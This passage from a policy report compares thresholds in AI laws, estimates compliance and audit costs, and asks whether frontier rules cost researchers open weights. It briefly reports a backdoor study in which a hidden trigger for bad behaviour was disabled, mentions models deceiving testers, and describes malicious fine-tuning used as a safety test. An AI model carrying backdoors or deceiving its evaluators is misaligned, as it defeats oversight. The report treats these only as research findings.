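Appenzeller and Perault prefer a trigger based on revenue, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers. Their firm invests in start-ups that spend heavily before they sell much, so this trigger would suit it. Who is covered depends heavily on the figure. They mention a Colorado proposal at $5 million, which would cover many start-ups, and a Texas one at $100 billion, which would probably leave out most companies whose main business is AI models. A revenue trigger alone would also cover banks and large universities and miss both start-ups in the table.

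a16z acknowledges one problem with California's $500 million figure. It knows of a small company that reached an annual run rate of $500 million (its latest month's sales times twelve) in about 15 months, which it says would put the company in the same category as Google. But the company would also have to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and the law counts the previous calendar year's actual revenue. If monthly sales rose steadily from zero to $42 million over 15 months, the company would have earned only about $310 million in that whole time. It would get at least a little longer to prepare.

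### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate whole companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They list questions that anyone writing a compute trigger must settle, such as whether to count failed runs or the compute used to generate synthetic data. States might settle these differently, so one model could be above the threshold in California and below it in New York. Their approach would also cover dangers that don't come from any single model, such as poor protection of secret training methods.

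Of the five triggers, this one is the least likely to cover universities, hobbyists and most nonprofits. It could still cover a frontier start-up. a16z estimates that the start-up with a $167 million run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations may have spent up to $1.7 billion in all. It would be covered if it spent more than $1 billion of that in one year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect their trigger to need updating less often than a compute threshold, but spending figures give some reason to doubt this. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At an annual rate, that is a ninetyfold rise in about three years, about the same growth as Epoch found for the largest training runs. Not all of this spending is research, but it shows how quickly a $1 billion figure can go from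 too high to low. They may still be right about the list of leading companies, which changes less than the companies' budgets.

Research spending is also hard for outsiders to check. When Epoch AI compared the research budgets of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai with the cost of their final training runs, it had to match accounts for one period with models released a quarter later. A regulator could demand to see a company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a regulator could also stop a company from splitting its spending among subsidiaries, since banking and labour law already have tests for common control.

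They acknowledge that their trigger, which applies to the largest firms, would not cover models well behind the frontier, even if those models became able to help people make biological weapons. They have no "very good answer" to that. They raise the possibility of strict rules on using and possessing powerful models, but have misgivings about the effect on personal liberty. Such rules would apply directly to anyone with a copy of the weights, so independent researchers have an interest in earlier measures that make the rules unnecessary.

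### Measuring capability directly

A trigger based on tests seems the most accurate, since the danger comes from what a model can do. It is also the only trigger in the table that covers both the start-up with excellent methods and the university group. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 for $87 leaves nearly all its abilities intact, so the group would have a model close to the frontier and, without an exemption, the same duties as a company that had spent tens of millions of dollars. A law could avoid this by covering only the original developer, or only changes that add dangerous abilities, but the second option would require the group to run tests to prove that its changes had added none.

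Ball and Ramakrishnan object that experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Some of these properties may appear during training, when they are hardest to detect. A developer would also have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring it under the law. That would hurt outside researchers, who rely on companies to investigate and publish what they find.

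California's test combines compute and revenue, which removes the oddest results in the table. The bank and the large university are not covered, because neither has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The start-up with excellent methods still has no duties, even if its model is as good as Google's.

### Who can change the numbers

The EU can adjust its thresholds more easily than California can. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission can also rewrite its guidelines, which set the 10^23 figure. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. If it did, New York and Illinois would probably need to amend their own laws to match, and until then a developer could be above the threshold in one state and below it in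 another.

Article 51(3) names two developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms would be a reason to lower it, and more efficient hardware would be a reason to raise it. If the Commission divided the threshold by 2.5, to 4 × 10^24, the systemic-risk duties would apply to the Swiss public model Apertus, at 6.3 × 10^24, but still not to DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. If it raised the threshold to 10^26, Apertus and a much larger successor would fall below it, but so would Llama 3.1 405B and probably Kimi K3.

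## What compliance costs, and who can carry it

Forecasters estimate that a large developer would spend between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year on the testing, paperwork and auditing that frontier laws require. No one appears to have published a measurement of what any company has spent. Google could easily afford that amount, but it would be a serious expense for a company with $10 million in revenue. The state laws require the expensive work only from developers in their upper tier, but the EU can require it from an open developer of any size whose model poses systemic risk.

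### The work involved

Compliance is a bundle of separate jobs, and some of them cost about the same whatever the size of the company.

| Task | How the cost behaves | Who owes it under the three state laws | Who owes it in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking whether the law applies | small, but more near a threshold | anyone near 10^26 operations | anyone near 10^23 or 10^25 |
| Writing a safety framework | mostly fixed | upper tier | systemic-risk providers |
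| Testing for dangerous capabilities | grows with the number and ability of models | upper tier | systemic-risk providers |
| Publishing documents about a model | small, at every release | both tiers | all GPAI providers, with fewer documents for open-source ones |
| Handling incidents | fixed to set up, then per incident | both tiers | systemic-risk providers |
| Securing weights | grows with the company | upper tier | systemic-risk providers |
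| Outside audit | partly fixed, grows with depth | upper tier, in Illinois only, from 2028 | no separate audit duty |
| Legal advice | fixed minimum, grows with the number of jurisdictions | anyone who is unsure | anyone who is unsure |

Most groups can do one multiplication to check whether a law applies to them. A developer close to a threshold needs proper records of all its training. If it releases models in Europe, those records also need to include the compute it used to generate synthetic data.

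A safety framework takes much the same effort at any large company because the law sets the subjects it must cover, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had already published a framework by May 2025. For them, the law added only the work of filling gaps and keeping the document current.

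Testing probably costs the most after security, and a company has to repeat it for each new model. An open developer also has to fine-tune its own model to find out what others could make it do by fine-tuning it. But an open developer saves on security, because it only has to guard the weights until it publishes them.

Whether a company has a thousand users or a hundred million, it needs someone who can recognise a reportable incident and report it before the deadline. Companies that operate in several places must meet several deadlines. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

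### The official American estimate

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's reporting order. Developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and owners of very large computing clusters would have had to notify BIS every quarter and answer its questions within 30 days. In the Federal Register (2024), BIS estimated that the rule would cover between zero and 15 new respondents and take them a combined 5,000 hours a year, but it gave no dollar figure.

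In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California study he also discusses, that comes to about $34,000 a year per company.

Trade groups told BIS that its estimate of 5,000 hours was far too low. They also wanted fewer reports. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) asked for one or two a year and 60 days to answer follow-up questions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for one. These groups represent companies that would have had to file, so they had an interest in a high estimate, but they also know more than BIS about how long such work takes.

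The highest figure Rinehart found came from Peko Wan, the head of a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. At the lawyers' wage, even the lower sum would buy about 5,700 hours, more than BIS expected from the whole industry. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. None of these estimates is good evidence, because nobody based them on a company's actual time sheets.

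AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a database entry from that November, still lists the rule as a proposal. President Trump revoked the underlying order two months later, so nobody could compare the estimate with a year of actual reports.

### European estimates

The most detailed forecast of compliance costs for models is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The nonprofit, which wanted stricter rules for large models, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, the most demanding version then under negotiation. It assumed that a company would need five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. It also assumed San Francisco salaries, which it put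 at two to three times the European level. It based the price of outside evaluation on conversations with experts and on costs in other regulated industries. For documentation and a quality-management system, it adapted the European Commission's 2021 estimates.

| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality system | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
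| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compute grows a hundredfold from the top of the table to the bottom, while the total cost less than doubles. If the forecast is roughly right, compliance is close to a fixed cost.

The Future Society called these costs negligible, but that conclusion depends on the investment it compared them with, which includes buying the chips outright and paying about half of OpenAI's 2022 staff for a year. A nonprofit that rents its chips would pay about $14 million for 10^25 operations at the price in the previous section. Compliance would add 7 percent to that bill, if a euro is treated as equal to a dollar. The European Commission estimates that such a training run costs more, tens of millions of euros,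 which would reduce the share to a few percent. Either way, a nonprofit would notice the cost but probably wouldn't abandon the project because of it.

Unlike the draft, the final Act exempts an open-source model at 10^24 operations from evaluation and technical documentation, so its developer would avoid most of the €0.82 million cost. Above 10^25 operations, the Act also requires cybersecurity and incident reporting. The Future Society included no separate cost for these, so its total for that level may be too low.

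An open-source developer below 10^25 still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. Neither seems to have a published cost estimate. If a lawyer charged $10,000 to help with both, an invented figure, that would be 7 percent of the $140,000 cost of a 10^23 run, the same share as the nonprofit's much larger bill. Keeping careful records would reduce the legal bill, since the developer could just copy its list of sources into the form.

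Some larger European figures are for high-risk systems, which are products for sensitive uses such as hiring or medicine and have their own section of the AI Act. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that bringing a high-risk system into compliance would cost about $600,000, plus $100,000 a year after that. A researcher who publishes a general model would not have these costs unless she also builds such a product.

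### The price of an audit

No company has yet had to undergo a frontier-AI audit by law, so audit prices are forecasts too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which argues for such audits, gives three price levels "with very high uncertainty":

- $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement of several weeks to a few months, in which the auditor relies largely on the company's own statements;
- about $1 million or more for several months of work, in which the auditor gathers direct evidence;
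- several million dollars a year for continuous access and specialised technical checks.

Illinois will require auditors to check whether a company followed its own framework. According to the paper, the cheapest audit cannot detect gaps between a company's documents and its practice. An Illinois audit done properly would therefore probably cost $1 million or more. The federal draft would require two audits a year, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that a federal official could order more, such as after a safety incident or a major change to a model. Companies could not budget for the extra audits in advance.

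An audit costs a company more than the auditor's fee. Homewood and colleagues also count the time of managers who negotiate the terms, employees who sit for interviews, and lawyers who decide which documents an outsider may see. They thought audits might be too expensive for smaller AI companies, because some of these costs do not depend on how much the auditor examines. To save money, they suggested narrowing the review and having a single employee deal with the auditor.

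### No estimate for the state laws

No one appears to have published an estimate of what SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law costs a developer. Legislatures commission fiscal analyses of bills, but these mainly count the government's own costs. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California’s AI oversight bill* gives examples from AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions rather than frontier models. The State Controller's Office expected to spend about $3.6 million on it from 2025 to 2028, and the Department of Justice up to $2.5 million. Neither figure measures the bill's effect on start-ups.

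For a large developer, the forecasts above add up to roughly $2 million, again counting a euro as a dollar: €644,000 for internal evaluation of one model at 10^26 operations, €360,000 for documentation and $1 million for an audit. This leaves out security, which could easily cost more than everything else, although a company with valuable weights would pay for much of that anyway.

The BIS estimate is the nearest comparison for the lower tier. It covers quarterly reports with follow-up questions, which are more work than one transparency report per release and a rare incident report, so $34,000 a year is probably more than enough for a company that does the work itself.

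### The same bill at different sizes

A hypothetical company that spends $2 million a year on compliance would spend 20 percent of its revenue if it earned $10 million, 0.4 percent if it earned $500 million, and 0.004 percent if it earned $50 billion. For the smallest company, that could be the whole engineering budget for a new product. The claim that regulation favours large companies is based on this arithmetic, which is sound, but whether a small company actually has to spend the 20 percent depends on the law.

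| Law | Could a company with $10 million in revenue owe the full set of duties? |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | yes, if it trained a covered model for more than $100 million |
| California, New York and Illinois | no, unless it belongs to a group with over $500 million in revenue |
| Federal draft | no, and below $50 million it would owe nothing |
| EU AI Act | yes, if its model poses systemic risk |

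Under the state laws, an independent company does not pay the full cost of compliance until its revenue passes $500 million. Companies just above that line pay the largest share of their revenue, and even that is under half a percent. Appenzeller and Perault, who favour revenue thresholds, warn that revenue can overstate what a company can spend on compliance, because training its models is so expensive. A company with $500 million in sales may be losing money, but the $2 million compliance cost is also a small part of what such a company spends on computing.

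Revenue can also understate what a company can afford. A start-up with $10 million in sales that trains a model above 10^26 operations needs about $139 million for the final training run alone. A $2 million compliance cost is 1.4 percent of that. Such a company could have afforded SB 1047's duties, whatever their other faults.

The fixed-cost argument is strongest in Europe, where a nonprofit with no sales could face the full set of duties after a $14 million training run. A hypothetical $2 million compliance bill would equal a seventh of its computing cost. Few organisations are in this position now. The Berlin think tank interface reports that the drafters of the Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any time. For the number to stay in that range, the EU would have to raise its threshold as more nonprofits and national projects reach 10^25 floating-point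 operations.

### Lessons from company audits and privacy law

The best measured evidence on fixed compliance costs comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts that followed the Enron scandal. It requires managers of public companies to assess their financial controls, and larger companies to have an auditor confirm the assessment. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that the smallest companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue. The largest paid 13 cents, as Fox News' *Sarbanes Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reproduces the figures for companies in between, which fall steadily as companies get larger. These are total audit fees, and small companies would have paid proportionally more for an audit even without the act.

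GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cost of crossing a threshold. It tracks 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's check between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees rose by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared early, and by $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that the sample does not represent all companies, but the pattern suggests that crossing the threshold brings a one-time jump in fees rather than a continuing rise.

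In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission eased the burden on small companies much as California did, by exempting many with less than $100 million in revenue, even if investors valued them highly. It had in mind biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before they sell anything, as many AI start-ups do. One biotechnology firm told GAO that losing the exemption would double its $500,000 audit fee and add $400,000 in internal costs.

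The exemption had drawbacks. In GAO's review of 100 corrected financial statements, exempt companies were more likely to have reported serious weaknesses in their controls. Some studies also found that investors demanded a higher return from companies that disclosed less. An AI start-up without an audit might find it harder to sell to a cautious hospital or bank.

The comparison is imperfect because accountants had audited company finances for generations before Sarbanes-Oxley, while AI auditors are few and have no agreed standards. Early AI audits may therefore cost more than later ones, though prices do not always fall. One audit-committee member told GAO that a company's fees rose from about $900,000 in 2012 to $3 million in 2024, although the auditing standard did not change in that time.

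People also compare frontier rules with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU, with only limited relief for small ones. A shop with ten employees has many of the same duties as a multinational. If the GDPR drove small firms out of business, that would be a good argument against frontier rules without a threshold, but a weak one against SB 53, which exempts those firms. It would be more relevant to the EU AI Act's basic tier, which also has no revenue test, though its duties are much narrower.

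California's privacy rules show another way small firms pay more. A state-commissioned study estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, at a cost of $6,768. Rinehart points out that many small businesses have no staff for this and would have to hire a consultant. At $148 an hour, the same 120 hours would cost $17,760. These figures are forecasts too, but a small AI laboratory without a lawyer would also have to hire outside help.

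### Costs for people who owe nothing

An exempt researcher may still have to pay to find out that she is exempt. The university group in the previous section spent $87 fine-tuning Kimi K3. Ten hours of the university lawyer's time to read SB 53's definitions would cost about $1,000 at the wage used above. The sum is small, and one opinion could serve every group on campus, but a hobbyist has no campus lawyer. A short official statement that ordinary fine-tuners have no duties would remove most of this cost. The one-third rule in the European Commission's guidelines already does something similar.

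The problem is harder if the exemption depends on facts the researcher does not have. Appenzeller and Perault describe developers who merge parts of several models, or combine one company's image-recognition model with another's image generator. If a law added up the training costs of all the parts, these developers would need figures from companies that have no reason to supply them. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because a developer only needs to know its own compute.

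Open projects can also fit badly into forms that assume a single owner. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, objected that reporting duties could weigh disproportionately on open-source projects, which do not easily fit traditional ideas of ownership and possession. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights. A company that had published its weights could have answered in a sentence, but a loose group of volunteers would first have had to decide who should answer. BIS defined "company" to include any organised group of persons and mentioned academic institutions and research centres as possible examples, so a university could no longer have relied on the word "companies" in the executive order to escape the duty. This would hardly have mattered at 10^26 operations, but BIS planned a separate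 survey for biological models, where the order's threshold was only 10^23.

Differences between state laws add little cost for now, because a researcher who is exempt in California is normally exempt in New York and Illinois too. New York's rule-making power could change that. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists this power among the main differences from California's law.

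The federal draft's line between development and deployment could also create legal costs. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers keep fine-tuning and updating models after release. A small firm that adapts an open model for its customers might be developing and deploying at once, and would need a lawyer to work out whose rules applied.

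Covered companies can also pass duties on by contract. To meet New York's 72-hour deadline, for example, a large developer might require business customers to report any serious incident to it within 24 hours. A start-up that the law does not cover would then need its own process for reporting incidents. There appears to be no public evidence on how common such terms are. Developers could impose them more easily on customers of closed models than on people who download open ones, since a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 contains no reporting duty.

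Finally, a company may respond to a narrow order by cutting off more people than the order covers. In 2026 the White House used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. According to the American Action Forum, Anthropic withdrew the models from all users to avoid the risk of breaking the order. The order did not involve a compute threshold, but Americans who had been using the models lost access even though it did not apply to them.

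## Whether duties on large developers cost researchers their models

A frontier law that places no duties on a university group can still hurt it if the law leads a company such as Meta to keep its model weights private. Research depends heavily on open weights, though seldom on those of the largest models. The evidence for this dependence is much stronger than the evidence that frontier rules have stopped companies from releasing weights. Chinese laboratories now supply most of the strongest open models, so if American companies stopped releasing theirs, many researchers would switch models rather than go without.

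### What researchers need weights for

Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its output, is the clearest case of research that needs open weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) compared what scientists can learn from closed and open-weight models in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They concluded that outside researchers cannot study a closed model's internal mechanisms, because it returns only text.

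Replication is hard without weights because companies change and retire their closed models. In one test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60 percent between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5, so nobody can repeat the test on them. A closed service may also add hidden instructions, filters or web search to the model, so a researcher who finds odd behaviour cannot tell which part of the system caused it. A closed model is still good enough for showing that a model can do something at all, or for generating answers that the researcher can check herself.

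Researchers need a model's weights to study fine-tuning, unless the company sells fine-tuning as a service, in which case the company decides what changes to allow. Researchers studying safeguards for open models always need the weights, because they have to test whether a safeguard survives retraining. Developers now filter dangerous material out of training data and train models to resist modification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists how well such methods work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence. Companies may not fill this gap because, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), they have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models.

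*The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, examined more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, and more than 130 that used closed models. The open models supported a wider range of uses. Nearly 90 percent of the papers using open models had academic authors, and about half had authors at companies. But CSET selected open-model papers that needed the weights, so its sample cannot show how common such papers are.

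*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) covers science as a whole, drawing on 157,446 papers that used language models between January 2023 and June 2026. Of the 2026 papers that used a single model family, 44.0 percent used an open-weight one. Of those that used several families, 87.2 percent included at least one open-weight family. These figures don't show how many papers needed an open-weight model. An author comparing ten models will include some open ones for breadth, and many of the single-family papers could probably have used a closed model instead.

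There appears to be no similar count for AI safety research. The closest is *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong that scored safety papers by how much they depended on capable models. It classed 6.5 percent of the 2023 papers and 1.9 percent of the 2025 papers as dependent on frontier models. Among the most-cited quarter of papers, the share was 7.3 percent. The analysis did not measure whether papers needed weights, but any study that needs frontier weights also needs a frontier model, so if the scores are right, at most a few percent of safety papers needed frontier weights. Demand may be higher, since researchers can't publish studies of weights that nobody released.

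In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and found that those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of downloads. Automated software inflates the totals for small models, but few university groups have the hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters.

Some findings from small models also carry over to larger ones. *Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a model with half a billion parameters and a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. The experimenters found an adjustment to the model's internal values that almost always stopped the trigger working. They then translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100 percent to under 5 percent. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method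 would work on a model hundreds of times larger, or that small models would exhibit behaviour such as sophisticated deception of testers at all. Researchers who want to look inside a model while it does something only the strongest models can do need weights close to the frontier, so they would lose most if large companies stopped publishing them.

### Why companies publish weights or stop

*To beat China, embrace open-source AI*, a Mint article by members of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, blames regulation for America's loss of ground in open models. It argues that American policymakers spent two crucial years treating open-source AI as a threat, citing SB 1047 as an example, and claims that "predictably" fewer American developers chose open source.

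The timing does not fit this explanation well. Meta released Llama 3.1, including the 405-billion-parameter version, in July 2024, while SB 1047 was before the California Assembly. Meta's share of new derivatives on Hugging Face peaked at 44 percent the next month, according to Lambert and Brand. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and President Trump revoked the federal reporting order in January 2025. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads only in the summer of 2025, when the federal government was encouraging open release. Companies plan models many months ahead, so fear of SB 1047 could have had a delayed effect, but the article names no company that cancelled a release because of it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) also reports that open-weight developers have grown in number faster than closed ones since 2023, but the comparison does not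 separate out American developers, so it can't settle the matter either.

Meta is the most important case, because Llama was for a time the default model for researchers. In April 2026 Meta replaced it with a closed model, Muse Spark. Mark Zuckerberg had prepared the public for this in July 2025, when he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. There were also commercial reasons. In July 2024 he had argued that publishing Llama cost Meta little because the company did not sell access to models, and that Meta would benefit as other people improved them. That benefit had shrunk by the time Muse Spark came out, as Llama's share of new derivatives had fallen to 11 percent by February 2026.

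Frontier rules gave Meta little reason to close its model. If Meta trains a model above California's threshold, it must publish a safety framework whether or not it releases the weights, and closing a model doesn't remove the EU's systemic-risk duties either. Closing does protect Meta from demands it could meet only if it controlled the released copies, such as a recall, and from lawsuits over what other people do with them. That may have influenced Meta's decision, but the company has not publicly given it as the reason.

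In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal device, but kept its strongest model closed. Google similarly keeps Gemini closed and publishes the weaker Gemma. A company might do this because it wants both subscription income and outside developers, or because it worries about misuse of its strongest models. The pattern alone can't show which motive mattered more.

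In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release of gpt-oss, saying that it needed further safety tests and that weights can't be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to be dangerous, as a criminal might, and reported that these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI published the weights in August. No California law required these tests at the time. Even if the larger version used all of its roughly 120 billion parameters for every token, it would have needed about 139 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. OpenAI kept its stronger GPT-5 closed, as it had done with earlier flagship models before any frontier rule existed.

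The best evidence that regulation can lead developers to withhold models from researchers is Meta's licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Beginning with Llama 3.2 in 2024, the licence gave no rights in these models to individuals living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that contained them. A doctoral student living in Berlin, for example, could not lawfully fine-tune the models. Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that it would withhold them because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation.

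However, Axios reported that Meta's problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, a privacy law, rather than complying with the AI Act. The licence fits this account. It excluded Europeans from an 11-billion-parameter model that could read images but let them use the text-only Llama 3.1 405B, the one above the Act's systemic-risk threshold. If Meta had been avoiding the duties on systemic-risk models, it would have excluded Europeans from the 405B model and let them use the smaller one.

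### Releases since January 2026, and what would show causation

American developers have continued to publish weights since SB 53 took effect. The start-up Thinking Machines launched an open-weight model in July 2026, and Meta released Muse Glimmer in August. But in almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open model had more parameters than the largest American one, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*.

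SB 53 probably required nothing for most of these releases, so they don't show that it is harmless. Muse Glimmer, for example, is far too small to reach 10^26 operations. A proper test would need an American company that had trained a model above the threshold and had to decide whether to publish it. So far no American company appears to have published one, but the cost of such a model is enough to explain that. The final training run alone costs about $139 million at the price assumed earlier, and a company that gives the weights away cannot easily earn that back. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital for this reason. The Manhattan Institute says the leading laboratories refuse to publish even their older models partly because they fear distillation.

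The most direct evidence that a rule reduced open releases would be an internal document showing that a company planned to publish a model and decided not to because of the rule. A public statement would be weaker evidence, since a company that wants to keep its model closed anyway has a reason to blame the rule.

Statistical tests could also help. If SB 53 deterred open release, the training compute of open models, but not closed ones, should bunch just below 10^26 operations. Companies able to cross that threshold should also have reduced their weight releases after January 2026, relative to companies too small to cross it. For now these tests would have little power, because few companies train models that large and one change of strategy at Meta could outweigh everything the others did. Kimi K3, the hacking incidents and the new laws all arrived within about a year, so it would be hard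 to separate their effects.

### A formal model of openness rules

In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) use game theory to predict how a company would respond to a rule that rewards openness. In their game, a "generalist" owns a general-purpose model and a "specialist" fine-tunes it for a particular market. Before they play, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open-source and sets a penalty for any model that falls short. The penalty represents the duties that open-source models are exempt from.

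The players first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses how open to make the model, from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open, with no restrictions on use). Finally, the specialist decides how much to improve it. Their payoffs, with the paper's symbols replaced by plain letters, are:

Generalist: b × [r × w + s × (1 − w)] − a × w − c × b × (1 − w) − p

Specialist: b × [1 − s × (1 − w)] − (b − a)² ÷ w − c × b × w

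Here, a is the model's performance before fine-tuning, b is its performance afterwards, and w is its openness. The generalist bargains for a share s of the revenue, r is the benefit to the generalist's reputation from being open, and c is the cost of running the model. The penalty p applies only if w is below the regulator's threshold. Openness makes fine-tuning cheaper for the specialist but reduces what the generalist can charge.

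Suppose the model starts out weak, with a = 0.1, r = 0.1 and c = 0.01, values from one of the paper's examples. Without regulation, the players split the revenue about equally, the generalist keeps the model closed, and each earns about 0.05. Suppose instead that the regulator sets the threshold at 0.5 and the penalty at 0.03, and the players agree that the generalist's share will be 80 percent. If the generalist keeps the model closed, it earns 0.049 after the penalty. If it opens the model to 0.5, the specialist raises performance to about 0.25, the generalist earns 0.061 and the specialist earns 0.104. Both earn more than they would without regulation. They could not have reached this deal alone, because without the penalty a generalist with an 80 percent share would earn more (0.079) by closing the model and leaving the specialist with almost nothing.

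The result is different for a strong model, which earns well without a specialist's help. The right combination of threshold and penalty can still make the generalist open the model, but the specialist then gains at the generalist's expense. If the threshold is too high relative to the penalty, the generalist keeps the model closed and pays the penalty, so the rule costs money without increasing openness. If both are too high, the generalist doesn't release the model at all.

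This game penalises closed models, whereas critics of frontier rules fear a burden on open ones. The penalty resembles the EU's exemption for open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold, but not SB 53. The game's payoffs can still show what a rule like SB 53 would do. If a transparency report costs the same for open and closed models, it lowers the payoff of every option by the same amount, so the generalist's best level of openness does not change. The cost could stop only a release that was barely worthwhile. A duty pushes a company towards closing its model only if it costs more for open models than for closed ones, as the EU's recall power might.

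Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out safety risks and competition between several developers of general models. A Chinese rival that gives away a comparable model could change the generalist's decision. Their game also leaves out independent researchers. Its specialist earns revenue and shares it with the generalist, but a university group that publishes an interpretability paper earns nothing, so neither player has a reason to consider the paper's value. A company that chooses its most profitable level of openness may therefore publish less than would be best for research.

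### Chinese models as substitutes

Researchers would still have plenty of strong open models if American companies released fewer of them. In September 2026 Hedlin listed four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the capable ones. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks.

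| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of the language models that Lambert and Brand track | 1.15 billion | 723 million | November 2023 to March 2026 |
| Share of downloads on Hugging Face | 41% | 36.5% | February 2025 to February 2026 |
| Share of new derivatives | 70% | about 26% | February 2026 |
| Share of open-weight use in papers with one model family | 60.5% | about 25% | January to June 2026 |

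The second row comes from Hugging Face, as cited by the Manhattan Institute, and the last from Dunivin. The American figure in the last row includes only Llama, Gemma and GPT-OSS, so it is slightly too low.

These totals overstate how far researchers outside China have switched. Dunivin adjusted for field and date and estimated that 37.1 percent of single-family papers with authors at Chinese institutions used Chinese open models in 2026. Among papers with no visible link to China, 9.2 percent used Chinese open models and 18.5 percent used other open models. Researchers outside China are thus still about twice as likely to use an American or European open model as a Chinese one, so losing the American models would affect them.

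Researchers could often switch easily to Chinese models, whose licences are generally better for them than American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 percent of Chinese models use the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of American models, according to the Manhattan Institute. Hugging Face's staff turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, when they investigated the attack on the company's servers.

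For some work, though, a Chinese model is a poor substitute. Studying why Meta's models behave as they do requires Meta's models. Other researchers may get results that depend on the model's politics. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned a subject such as Tibet, even though the subject had nothing to do with the code. A researcher who did not know this could mistake it for a general weakness of language models, although she could investigate it because she would have the weights.

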